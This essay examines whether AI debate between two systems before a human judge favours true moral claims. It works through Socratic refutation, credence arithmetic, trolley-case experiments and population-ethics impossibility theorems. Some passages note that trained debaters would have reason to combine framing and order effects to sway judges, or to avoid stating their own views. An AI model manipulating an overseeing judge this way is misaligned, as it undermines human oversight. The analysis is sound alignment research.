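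Vlastos suggested that Socrates relied on an assumption he never argued for, (A), that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. If Polus had taken back step 2, then Socrates could have found other true things that Polus believed and started again. Vlastos added a second assumption, (B), that Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent. It follows that they are all true, including his moral premises, because a false one would conflict with something else he believes. Vlastos thought that Socrates had learned (A) from experience, since everyone he questioned held beliefs that contradicted their mistakes. The main evidence that Socrates held (A) is his warning in Plato that unless Callicles can refute him, there will be "no agreement between you, Callicles, and Callicles".

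Richard Kraut replied in the same volume that there was no problem to solve. Every argument has premises that nobody has argued for, and it can still be a proof. Socrates's premises, such as that doing well and doing badly are opposites, often seem compelling at face value. Kraut also thought (A) astonishingly arrogant, because Socrates had a finite number of arguments and could not seriously expect to find a new one every time someone rejected his premises. Vlastos then conceded that nothing outside the *Gorgias* supports attributing (A) to Socrates. In the other dialogues, he said, Socrates picks premises so reasonable and firmly held that he runs no serious risk of anyone withdrawing them.

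Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith (1984) objected that experience could not have taught Socrates (A). Each conversation showed that some beliefs conflicted, but never which of them were true. Consistent beliefs can also be false. In their example, a person consistently believes that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that he can fly. They also noted that Socrates uses premises that aren't moral, so the truth of his moral beliefs would not be enough to establish his conclusions.

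Potter found a further difficulty. Suppose I have a false belief and only one true belief that contradicts it. I notice the conflict, don't know which to give up, and drop the true one. My beliefs are now consistent, but I am worse off. (A) would remain true of me only if there were true beliefs I could not give up.

Hugh Benson concluded that Socrates shows only that people lack the knowledge they claim. The matching verdict in an AI debate would be "we don't know yet", which Irving wants judges to accept when there is a good case for it. If Alice is defending an answer, she would need to show more than her opponent's lack of knowledge to win.

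### Why doubts must sum to at least 1

The logic becomes clearer with numbers. Let a judge's credence in a claim be the probability the judge gives to its being true, from 0 to 1, and let the judge's doubt be 1 minus the credence. If three claims cannot all be true, at least one is false. The probability that at least one of several claims is false can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. So the doubts must satisfy

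(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*) ≥ 1,

where *p*, *q* and *r* are the three credences. In other words, the credences can sum to at most 2. The doubts sum to exactly 1 if the judge is sure that only one of the claims is false, and to more if two or three might be.

Suppose the judge takes step 3 for granted and has credence 0.6 in Polus's thesis, 0.9 in step 1 and 0.8 in step 2. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7. Once Socrates points out the conflict, the doubts must sum to at least 1, so the judge must add at least 0.3, but logic does not determine how to divide it among the three claims.

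| Judge's credences | Thesis: suffering wrong is worse | Step 1: doing wrong is more shameful | Step 2: the more shameful is more painful or worse | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conflict is noticed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| New doubt falls on the thesis | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New doubt falls on step 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New doubt falls on step 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
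| Rule out all three being true and rescale | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

Socrates wants the second row and Callicles the third. The last row comes from probability theory, assuming the judge had treated the three claims as independent. The judge's initial probability that all three were true was then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. Since the claims turn out not to be jointly possible, the judge rules out that case and scales up the remaining 0.568 to 1. The credence in the thesis becomes (0.6 − 0.432) ÷ 0.568, or about 0.30. The thesis loses most because it was the least certain to begin with.

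The same argument can have the opposite effect on another judge. By the same calculation, someone who begins with 0.9 confidence in the thesis, 0.9 in step 1 and 0.6 in step 2 ends with about 0.81 in the thesis and 0.22 in step 2, and so concludes that Socrates' account of the shameful is probably wrong.

Arguments also lose force as they need more premises. Suppose a judge has credence 0.6 in a thesis. A single premise that contradicts the thesis, held with credence 0.9, would lower that to 0.13. If it takes five premises together to contradict the thesis, each held with credence 0.9, the judge's credence falls only to 0.38, because it is more likely that at least one of the five is false.

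### The condition for an advantage

In an AI debate, each side looks for premises that contradict the other's position. Suppose Alice defends a true moral claim and Bob denies it. Let *a* be the judge's credence that all of Alice's premises against Bob are true, and *b* the same for Bob's premises against Alice. Suppose also that the judge starts undecided about the claim, and again treats it and the two sets of premises as unrelated until the debaters point out the conflicts.

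The judge initially gives probability *a* to Alice's premises all being true and probability *b* to Bob's all being true. If Alice's claim is true, at least one of Bob's premises is false, which the judge gave a probability of 1 − *b*. If Bob's claim is true, at least one of Alice's premises is false, which the judge gave a probability of 1 − *a*. The odds in favour of Alice's claim, which is the true one, are therefore (1 − *b*) to (1 − *a*), and they favour her exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, the odds are 0.4 to 0.2, so the judge ends up two thirds confident in the truth.

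So consistency gives truth an advantage if the judge is more confident in the premises that contradict false moral claims than in those that contradict true ones. The difference must be larger if the judge starts out favoring the false claim. For example, if the judge initially gives Alice's true claim a probability of 0.3, then *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6 raise it to 0.63, but lowering *a* to 0.8 raises it only to 0.46.

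Vlastos's assumption (A) would not be enough to meet this condition, because conflict between beliefs is symmetrical. If steps 1, 2 and 3 together contradict Polus's thesis, then the thesis together with steps 1 and 3 contradicts step 2. Under (A), there are always true beliefs for Alice to use against a false one, but Bob can use the false belief against any of them. The outcome depends on which belief the judge holds more firmly. Debates also have a fixed length, so true beliefs that Alice cannot find in time don't help her.

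Brickhouse and Smith came closer to the condition in a later paper (1991). They argued that examination reveals which moral beliefs a person holds most deeply, and that the person then gives up the shallower ones. They recognized that if somebody's deepest moral beliefs were wrong and the shallower ones right, Socrates's questions would make that person more immoral. In their reading, Socrates thought that people's deepest moral beliefs are right, and his evidence was that those who disagreed with him always yielded in the end.

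Socrates' record is weak evidence for AI debate. He was nearly always the better arguer and nearly always on the same side, so we cannot tell how much of his success came from the strength of his position and how much from his skill. Training by self-play would give both sides about the same skill. Potter adds that a false belief can survive many examinations because the arguments against it were poor.

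### What supports the condition and what would defeat it

Truth has one real advantage. True claims are all consistent with one another, so any valid argument against a true claim must contain at least one false premise. Alice can, in principle, use only true premises. If judges are generally surer of true moral premises than of false ones, this should make *a* larger than *b*. The same reasoning applies if "true" means what the judge would accept after full reflection, provided those views are consistent.

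The condition is most plausible when a mistaken view is isolated and conflicts with much else the judge firmly believes, as when an employer's reaction to a name on a résumé contradicts their own belief in fair treatment. The argument also doesn't need unusual premises. Ronald Polansky, another critic of Vlastos, observed that quite surprising conclusions can follow from ordinary beliefs, as in the refutation of Polus. If he is right, an honest debater could correct a widespread moral error by starting from beliefs that nearly everybody accepts.

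But Bob also chooses his premises. He needs only one false premise, and he will pick the one the judge is least likely to question. It doesn't matter much whether judges are surer of true premises on average, because the debate will be between the most convincing set of true premises and the most convincing set that includes a false one. Step 2 shows that a doubtful premise can look harmless. It is an abstract remark about beauty, supported by examples from bodies and music, and Polus praised it before he saw where it led.

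A false belief that everybody shares is worse still. Potter thinks this unlikely, since somebody usually disagrees with any given belief, but the *Gorgias* may contain an example. Polus says that Archelaus had no right to the throne because his mother was a slave of Alcetas, his father's brother, and that in justice Archelaus was Alcetas's slave too. Socrates says that he doesn't admit a single point of what Polus has told him, but he then disputes whether Archelaus is happy and never questions whether a child can justly be born a slave. A debater before an Athenian judge could have used that premise safely. Alice could have attacked it only from other beliefs that the judge held more firmly than the belief that slavery was just.

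The condition may also fail because the judge is about equally sure of all the conflicting claims, as seems to happen with some sets of intuitions about population size. Then *a* and *b* are close, and small differences in presentation could decide the verdict.

Researchers could estimate *a* and *b* by asking people how confident they are in each premise before telling them what it implies. For moral questions that nearly everyone now considers settled, such as slavery, they could check whether *a* tends to be larger. For a contested question, they could measure both numbers and still not know which one belonged to the true side.

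## The trolley cases: answering one intuition with another

Socrates argued with Polus from general claims, but moral philosophers today more often argue from invented cases. The best known involve a runaway trolley. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed several later versions. These cases are a hard test for AI debate because the philosophers who invent them stipulate all the facts. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence about how people react to the cases, but debaters have nothing else to look up.

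Suppose Alice argues that killing one person to save five is at least permissible, and Bob denies it.

### A debate in eight moves

Alice opens with the switch case, in which a trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. She says the bystander may divert it because five deaths are worse than one. The judge can check only their own reaction, which will probably agree with hers. In one experiment collected in Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014), 94% of the people who saw this case first found it acceptable to divert the trolley. But that supports only her verdict on this case, not her reason for it, since many other principles would permit the same act.

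Bob replies with the footbridge case, in which the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley. Pushing him off would kill him and save the five. Bob says that pushing him is wrong although Alice's principle permits it, which would make the case a counterexample. The judge can confirm that the principle permits it, because the number of deaths is the same in both cases, and can then consult their own reaction to the push. Bob explains the difference by saying that the man on the bridge would die as a means of saving the others, whereas the person on the side track would die as a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. The two cases alone cannot confirm this doctrine, because they also differ in other ways. For example, only the footbridge case requires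 the bystander to lay hands on someone.

Alice answers with the loop case from Thomson's paper "The Trolley Problem" (1985). The side track now rejoins the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from the other side if the one person's body did not stop it. Diverting it therefore uses that person as a means. Thomson thought the extra track could not make a major moral difference, so if diverting the trolley is permissible in the switch case, it should be permissible in the loop case too. The judge can verify that the added track is the only change and that the plan now depends on hitting the one person. If the judge still thinks diverting the trolley is permissible, Bob's explanation fails.

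Bob then gives up double effect as an explanation but keeps the intuition, saying that the judge knew pushing was wrong before anyone mentioned the principle. As in the kidney debate, this is legitimate because the intuition never rested on the principle. But the judge can hold Bob to the concession if he brings double effect back later.

Alice now tries to debunk the intuition, using the work of Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was "up close and personal", as it is on the footbridge. In "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008), Greene argued that judgements like the one against pushing come from emotional responses that evolved to deal with violence at close quarters. Alice concludes that the judge should discount the reaction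 and count the lives. Experiments can test her causal claim that physical closeness produces the reaction. But her argument also needs the moral claim that physical closeness doesn't matter, which the judge has to accept or reject directly.

Bob takes this point from "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) by the philosopher Selim Berker. Berker argued that the argument doesn't depend on the brain scans, because its force comes from an intuition about which features of a case matter. He added that evolution presumably shaped our preference for saving more lives as well. Greene's team had reported that people who approved of personal harms took longer to answer, as if they had to override an emotion. Berker also objected that the averages mixed real dilemmas with cases that nearly everyone rejects at once, such as killing an unpleasant boss. The judge can check that objection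 against the data, and can see that Alice's conclusion doesn't follow without her moral premise.

Alice falls back on the switch case. She argues that nothing Bob has said so far counts against diverting the trolley there, so it is at least sometimes right to kill one person to save five. The judge should notice that this is weaker than Alice's original claim.

Bob ends by attacking the intuition that the bystander may turn the trolley. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson gave up the view she had defended in 1985 and concluded that the bystander must let the five die. She imagined a third option, in which the bystander can divert the trolley onto himself. It seems wrong for him to kill the other person when he could sacrifice himself instead. He has no duty to sacrifice himself, and few people would. But Thomson argued that someone who would not sacrifice himself is not entitled to sacrifice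 a stranger, even when the third option isn't available. The judge can consult their own reaction to the case with three options. Extending the conclusion to the case with two options requires another premise, that what the bystander would do in a different situation limits what he may do in this one. Alice can attack that premise by asking about a bystander who would gladly have died.

She would need a ninth move to do so, and Bob could answer it with another case. As long as both have cases to offer, the verdict may depend on where the debate happens to stop.

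### Which feature causes the reaction?

When a debater says that two cases differ morally because of some feature, the judge should check for other differences between them. The switch and footbridge cases differ in more than one way. A later experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), removed one of these differences. It added a case in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person through a trap door into the trolley's path. The person still dies as a means, but nobody pushes him.

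The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each saw the switch and either the push or the trap door, and rated the act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.3 for the push, 4.5 for the trap door and 3.7 for the switch, so removing the push closed about half of the gap between the footbridge and the switch. Greene was right that physical contact affects the judgement, but the other half needs a different explanation, and double effect is one candidate.

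The experiment also bears on the moral premise in Alice's debunking argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether helping several people by harming one is better, worse or the same when the harm is personal and face-to-face rather than less personal. Around 60% in both groups said it was the same. So most of these judges accepted the general principle that closeness does not matter, though their ratings of the cases suggest that it influenced them. They resemble the employers who reject racial bias and still respond to the name on a résumé. Berker is right that debunking needs a moral premise, but many judges already hold this one, so Alice's argument has real force against them.

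The same results show how an example can lend support to the wrong principle. Double effect applies equally to the push and the trap door. Yet among non-philosophers, 60% of those who saw the push endorsed double effect, compared with 50% of those who saw the trap door. Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. So if Bob uses the push as his example, some of the agreement he wins for double effect may come from people's dislike of shoving someone off a bridge. Alice can expose this by asking the judge to consider the trap door instead.

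### Does the reaction survive a change of order?

A judge should put less trust in a reaction that would have been different if the cases had come in another order. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested for such order effects in professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. They varied the order of paired cases about double effect, harming versus failing to help, and moral luck, where the same conduct happens to turn out well or badly. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree.

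The 2015 experiment repeated the test with the trolley cases. Half of the participants were instructed to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

| Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015 | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the switch (4 is neutral) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Average rating of the push | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Average rating of the trap door | 4.3 | 4.8 |
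| Rated the push and the switch alike | 24% | 45% |
| Rated the trap door and the switch alike | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two cases alike | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers who rated their two cases alike | 42% | 52% |

People who saw the switch case first rated diverting the trolley as slightly good on average, while those who had just considered a push or a trap door rated it as slightly bad. Reflection roughly doubled the time people took, but neither reflection nor expertise reduced this order effect. The effect looks larger among ethics specialists, but there were only 99 of them and the difference from other philosophers was not statistically significant.

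Defenders of philosophical intuitions could once object that the early experiments had tested only laypeople. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls this the expertise defence and credits Schwitzgebel and Cushman with the pioneering test of it. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested five well-known biases on ethicists and laypeople. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, though they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. So choosing moral philosophers as judges would help less than one might hope.

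An order effect can be reasonable, because considering the footbridge may make a judge notice a reason against killing that also applies to the switch. But if people were only learning from the cases, those who had seen both should end up with similar views. The best evidence on this is the question about double effect, which participants answered after seeing both cases. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch type of case first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who saw the push type first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect on principles did not reappear. The second study was not an exact repeat, and only 66 of its philosophers took part under conditions close to the original. Still, it suggests that order changes how people rate cases more reliably than it changes the principles they accept afterwards.

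The success of Alice's third move depends heavily on the order of the cases. In an experiment by Liao and colleagues that Demaree-Cotton includes, 34% of people rejected diverting the trolley on the loop if they had just seen the switch, but 56% rejected it if they had just seen the footbridge. Bob presented the footbridge just before Alice introduced the loop, so most judges might well reject diverting the trolley in the case she is using to refute him. She would do better to remind the judge of the switch first.

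### How many people change their minds?

Demaree-Cotton gives the most optimistic reading of such experiments. If 90% of people call an act right under one presentation and 20% do under another, she infers that the presentation determined the answer of 70% and made no difference to the other 30%. Using this method on a range of studies of order and wording, she found that on average about 80% of judgements would have been the same either way. She thinks that may be reliable enough for people to trust an intuition until they find a reason not to. She also expects everyday moral judgements to be steadier, since the experiments mostly used strange dilemmas that people have no strong opinions about.

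The true share of unchanged judgements could be well below the calculated 80%, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If a change of order turns 30 people in 100 against an act and 10 in favour of it, the totals differ by only 20, although 40 people have changed their answer. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, also object that a difference between groups does not give the probability that any one person's judgement depends on the presentation. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experimenters need to test the same people under both presentations. They did this for four kinds of framing effect, and say that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of moral judgements.

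McDonald and colleagues also ran a meta-analysis of 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, to test whether people judge differently when a description mentions lives saved rather than lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the judges approve of an act under one wording, about 59% would approve under the other with an effect of 0.22, and about 69% with an effect of 0.50. A shift of this size could decide a close debate but would rarely overturn a strong majority.

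A debate does expose the judge to both wordings, since Alice will talk about saving five and Bob about killing one. Some evidence suggests this helps. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people to choose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first description they read was about how many would die, and 32% did when it was about how many would be saved. People then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their answers were closer to an even split, so reading both descriptions weakened the effect but did not remove it.

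Demaree-Cotton herself raises the further difficulty that, outside the laboratory, several such influences may act on a judgement at once. If three acted independently and each left 80% of judgements unchanged, only about 51% would escape all three. When she wrote, nobody had measured how they combine. Debaters looking for anything that might sway the judge would have good reason to combine them.

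In six experiments with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that which of two acts people considered worse could depend on whether they judged the acts separately or side by side (*Moral preference reversals*). Debaters nearly always present cases side by side, because a counterexample works by comparison. A judge could guard against this effect by rating each case alone, in random order, before the debate, and then asking the debaters to explain any rating that changed.

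### Does one counterexample change a moral belief?

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tests something close to Bob's second move. In the case it uses, a surgeon could take one person's organs to save five dying patients. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong. Most people also agree that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The experiment tested whether people who had judged the transplant case would agree less with the principle.

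In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged a series of short stories, which included the transplant case for only one group. They then rated several statements on a sliding scale, including the principle. Those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations. About six hours later, 67 of the participants rated it again, and the difference was still 0.59. In a second experiment, in which 117 people completed both parts, some rated the principle only after the delay. The effect was smaller among these people but still present. About 67% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had not read the transplant case agreed with the principle more than one who had. The figure was about 80% among people who had also rated the principle immediately. An earlier study by Horne and others had found a large effect with the footbridge case.

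The change is impressive because nobody argued with the participants or pointed out the conflict. Horne and colleagues suggest that people resist outside evidence but pay attention to conflicts between their own beliefs. If they are right, that supports debating by counterexample, which works by finding such conflicts.

However, it was easy to find a counterexample to the principle, since it says "always" and "whatever means necessary". Horne and colleagues accept that some participants may not have thought of killing when they first read those words, and so realized what they had agreed to only when they read the transplant case. About two thirds of the participants dropped out before the second part, although the dropouts' first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who returned. The experiment also cannot show that anybody's beliefs improved, because if the principle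 is true, the counterexample made people less confident of a truth.

Alice can easily construct a counterexample too. If Bob says that killing one person to save others is never right, she can raise the number saved from five to a million, and some judges would then lower their confidence in his rule. Horne and colleagues tested a case against only one kind of principle, so we cannot tell from their results which side would lose more from such an exchange.

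### Refutation or cost

WritePhilosophy's *Counterexamples*, a guide for students, states the strict view that one raven that isn't black disproves the claim that all ravens are black, and one permissible murder disproves the claim that murder is impermissible. The logic is correct. But people can look at a raven and agree on its colour, while whether pushing the man is wrong is part of what Alice and Bob disagree about.

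Alice can therefore keep her principle and say that the bystander should push. The judge then has to give up either the principle or the intuition that pushing is wrong. Doubts about conflicting claims must sum to at least 1, so the choice depends on how sure the judge was of each. Many judges are not very sure about the footbridge. The average rating of pushing was 5.3, only moderately on the bad side of neutral. In the experiment in which 94% accepted the switch, between 46% and 48% accepted pushing the man, depending on the order, so for nearly half of those people the footbridge would not be a counterexample.

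A counterexample does refute a claim when the claim has no exceptions and the debater who made it accepts the verdict on the case. If Alice admits that pushing is wrong, then "it is always right to kill one to save five" is false, however the considerations are weighed. That is why she had to retreat to saying that it is sometimes right. Her retreat is useful because a judge might otherwise have applied the stronger claim to real decisions. But if Alice claims only that the number of lives saved is an important consideration, the footbridge case shows only that other considerations matter too. The judge then has to weigh them against each other, which is a separate problem.

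A cautious claim is harder to refute whether or not it is true, so debaters have an incentive to avoid absolute claims. Training would probably teach them to avoid such claims. Judges can reduce this incentive by asking a debater who relies on a principle to say in advance which cases it covers and which it does not.

### Debunking from both sides

Either debater can argue that the other's intuition has a suspect cause. Alice says that the footbridge reaction comes partly from physical contact. Bob can say that people accept diverting the trolley because they do it at a distance, with a switch. Thomson suggested something similar in 2008. She thought that so many people approve of diverting the trolley because the number of lives saved makes the act attractive and the mildness of the means hides how bad it is.

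Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that debunking large classes of moral beliefs faces a dilemma. Either the suspect cause is not a main basis of the beliefs, or it is but does not make them unjustified. The footbridge case illustrates both problems. Physical contact looks like a bad reason for a moral judgement, but it explains only about half of the difference between judgements about the footbridge and the switch. Emotion may explain much more, but an emotional reaction to killing someone is not obviously a mistake. Kumar and May think that more limited debunking arguments can escape the dilemma, and a debate about two particular cases leaves room for such arguments.

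Both sides can use debunking, but their evidence will not always be equally good. Removing the push weakens Bob's intuition, while changing the order mostly weakens Alice's. In the 2015 ratings, changing the order moved the switch by a full point and the push by 0.3. In the experiment that produced the 94% figure, acceptance of the switch fell to 78% when people saw the footbridge first, while acceptance of the push stayed about the same. A small study by Wiegmann and colleagues, with 25 people in each order, found a larger difference of the same kind. When the least acceptable cases came first, the share who said one should not divert the trolley rose from 32% to 68%, while for the footbridge it rose only from 76% to 80%.

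A judge who heard only about physical contact would lean towards Alice, and one who heard only about order would lean towards Bob. Debate helps here because each debater has a reason to mention the evidence the other leaves out. This evidence consists of factual claims about experiments, so the judge can check it the same way as the claims about kidney donors.

It is harder to say what the judge should conclude from the checks. The firmer intuition may be false, since people can hold a prejudice regardless of the order in which they hear the cases. Debunking would favour the truth if false moral intuitions were unstable more often than true ones, or more often due to features that the judge agrees are irrelevant. The trolley experiments cannot show whether either is the case, because nobody knows which answers to the trolley cases are right.

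## Population ethics: when every position conflicts with some intuition

In the trolley debate, each side could always produce another case, but neither could prove that the judge's reactions to the cases were incompatible, because some complicated principle might have fitted them all. In population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that some short lists of intuitions most people share cannot all be true.

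The best-known list goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The argument uses a number to represent how well a person's whole life goes. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is worse than no life at all.

### The mere addition argument

Suppose Alice wants to convince the judge that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Most people reject this at once, so she starts with three populations that are easier to compare:

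- A has 1 billion people at 100.
- A+ has the same 1 billion people at 100 and another 1 billion at 20.
- B has 2 billion people at 70.

A+ seems no worse than A, since the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else is affected. B seems better than A+, because total welfare rises from 120 billion to 140 billion, the average rises from 60 to 70, and everyone is equally well off. So B seems better than A. That conclusion may not sound too bad. *Reasons and Persons* compares a similar pair of populations. According to *Was lockdown life worth living?*, Parfit suggested that people in the larger one might have worse housing, overcrowded schools and more pollution, but would still have good lives.

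Alice can now treat B as the new A and repeat the argument. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.7. After two rounds there are 4 billion people with a welfare of 49 each. After 13 rounds there are about 8.2 trillion people at 0.97, and by the same reasoning this population is better than the original A. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

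A judge who finds this repugnant has four intuitions that cannot all be kept:

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anybody else, does not make an outcome worse.
2. Of two populations of the same size, one with perfect equality and a higher total and average is better than an unequal one.
3. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. (This is transitivity.)
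4. A population of very happy people is better than any population, however large, of people with lives barely worth living.

Parfit suggested that the first step may fail because A+ and A cannot be compared precisely, so that A+ is neither worse than A nor at least as good. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, avoids this objection with a first step that benefits everyone. He starts with 1 million people at a welfare level of 100, raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. The original million are better off, and the others would rather live at 1 than not live at all, so the new population seems better, not merely no worse. He then puts all 100 million people at 3, which raises total welfare from 200 million to 300 million and removes the inequality. This argument needs only two steps, and he considers the Repugnant Conclusion one of the few real theorems in ethics.

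### What each theory gives up

Alice defends the total view, which ranks populations by total welfare and implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Bob has to reject one of her premises, and he can choose from several theories that do so.

On the average view, the population with higher average welfare is better, so A+ is worse than A. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold above zero, and lives below the threshold make the world worse. If the threshold is 10, the populations in Alice's series improve until the fourth round, when there are 16 billion people at 24, and then get worse. On a person-affecting view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson defended, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. The extra people in the huge population have no welfare in the small one, so the huge population is not better for them,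 and it is worse for the people who exist in both.

Alice has a counterexample to each of these, and Bob has one to the total view.

| View | Verdict that most people would reject |
|---|---|
| Total | 1 billion people at −100 together with 201 billion at 1 (sum: 101 billion) are better than 1 billion people at 100 (sum: 100 billion). |
| Average | If 1 billion people are at 100, adding 1 million people at −100 (average: 99.8) is better than adding 1 billion at 50 (average: 75). |
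| Critical-level, threshold 10 | 1 million people at −100 (value: −110 million) are better than 23 million people at 5 (value: −115 million). |
| Person-affecting | Raising 1 billion people from 100 to 101 while creating 10 billion people at −100 is an improvement. |

The verdict against the total view is an instance of what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). It is harder to accept than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion because the population ranked as better includes people who suffer terribly. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius calls the verdict against the average view the Sadistic Conclusion. The verdict against the critical-level view is a stronger form of the Sadistic Conclusion.

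Bob can sometimes repair his theory. If he holds a person-affecting view, he can say that new people's suffering makes an outcome worse but their happiness doesn't make it better. That handles the case in the table, but Huemer's three populations remain a problem. The second is better than the first, because the original million are better off. The third is better than the second, because the same people exist in both and 99 million of them gain 2 each, while 1 million lose 98 each. But the first is better than the third, because the original million are worse off in the third and the happiness of the others doesn't count. Bob's ranking is circular, so it violates transitivity.

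Other philosophers have tried compromises in which extra lives count for less as the population grows. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng described one such theory, although he doesn't accept it. Arrhenius applies one version of it to a single person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives the population a value of about 92, and adding one person at −1 gives it about 94, so under this theory it is better to add the unhappy person. Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, find that, given plausible assumptions about how many people ever live, two leading theories of this kind can respect even a very weak form of the first intuition only if they are almost the same as the total view.

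### A proof that no theory will do

Perhaps nobody has thought of the right theory yet. Arrhenius has tried to rule this out with a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that no theory can satisfy a certain list of conditions. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives much shorter proofs of six of them. The third is especially useful here because it doesn't rely on the first of Parfit's intuitions, which many of his opponents are happy to drop. In plain words, its conditions are:

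- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
- **Inequality aversion.** If some people are at a high level and enough others are at a low one, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between.
- **Non-sadism.** Adding people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding people with lives worse than nothing.
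- **Non-extreme priority.** For some number of people, raising them all from lives barely worth living to excellent lives makes up for one person falling from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

The theorem also assumes transitivity. To follow the proof, suppose that a million people are enough for the last condition and 100 billion for the second.

1. Start with 1,000,001 people at 3 and 1 billion people at 100.
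2. Lower one of the people at 3 to −1 and raise the other million to 100. By non-extreme priority, this is at least as good.
3. Replace the person at −1 with 100 billion people at 1. By non-sadism, this is at least as good.
4. Put everyone at 2. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good.
5. Put everyone at 3. By dominance, this is better.

The first and last populations both contain 1,000,001 people at 3. The rest of the first population is 1 billion excellent lives, and the rest of the last is about 101 billion lives barely worth living. So adding the 101 billion is better than adding the 1 billion. The exact numbers do not matter, because the conditions only require that some numbers are large enough.

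Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a step. The average and critical-level views reject step 3, while the total view accepts every step and the conclusion. Simon Knutsson disputes the claim that population ethics has no satisfactory answers, and he thinks the disagreement probably comes down to people's different intuitions. One example is the idea that some people's happiness can counterbalance the suffering of others, which he connects with Arrhenius's theorems. A judge who rejects that idea can stop at step 2.

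Inequality aversion is also open to doubt. It is less plausible if some goods are so valuable that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for losing them. Parfit was drawn to this idea and gave the example of losing Mozart's music. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and that other composers form a series from Haydn down to Enya, each only slightly inferior to the last, so it is hard to see where such an enormous gap in value could come from.

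The 2011 theorem goes further because it assumes only something close to the falsity of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, not that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could repair it only by proving a slightly weaker result, which he considers not much less repugnant. A mistake like this would be a good reason to trust debate, because a judge who couldn't have found it might still see it when a debater points to the faulty step.

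### Two valid refutations

Suppose the judge shares all of Parfit's intuitions and those behind the table, and rules against a debater if the opponent shows that the debater's position contradicts one of them. Alice defends the total view and Bob defends the average view. Bob refutes Alice with the enormous population, and Alice refutes Bob with the million people in torment. Neither has made a factual mistake or drawn an invalid inference, and the judge accepts the premises of both refutations.

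Even if one of the two views is true, its defender is as certain to lose as the other debater. The same would happen with any other pair of theories that answer all these questions consistently, because the judge's intuitions are inconsistent and a consistent theory must contradict at least one. A judge who follows the rule therefore cannot distinguish the true theory from the false ones, and the result depends on which debater has to commit to a theory or which attacks first.

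Under this rule, training would teach debaters to say as little as possible about their own view and attack the opponent's, but a debater who never defends an answer doesn't help the judge find one. The proof that the intuitions conflict shows that the judge's doubts about those intuitions must sum to at least 1. Alice and Bob can both use that fact, so it doesn't help either side. Inconsistent judges also cause problems for the formal guarantees of debate, as the discussion of protocols with proofs will show.

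### Comparing the costs

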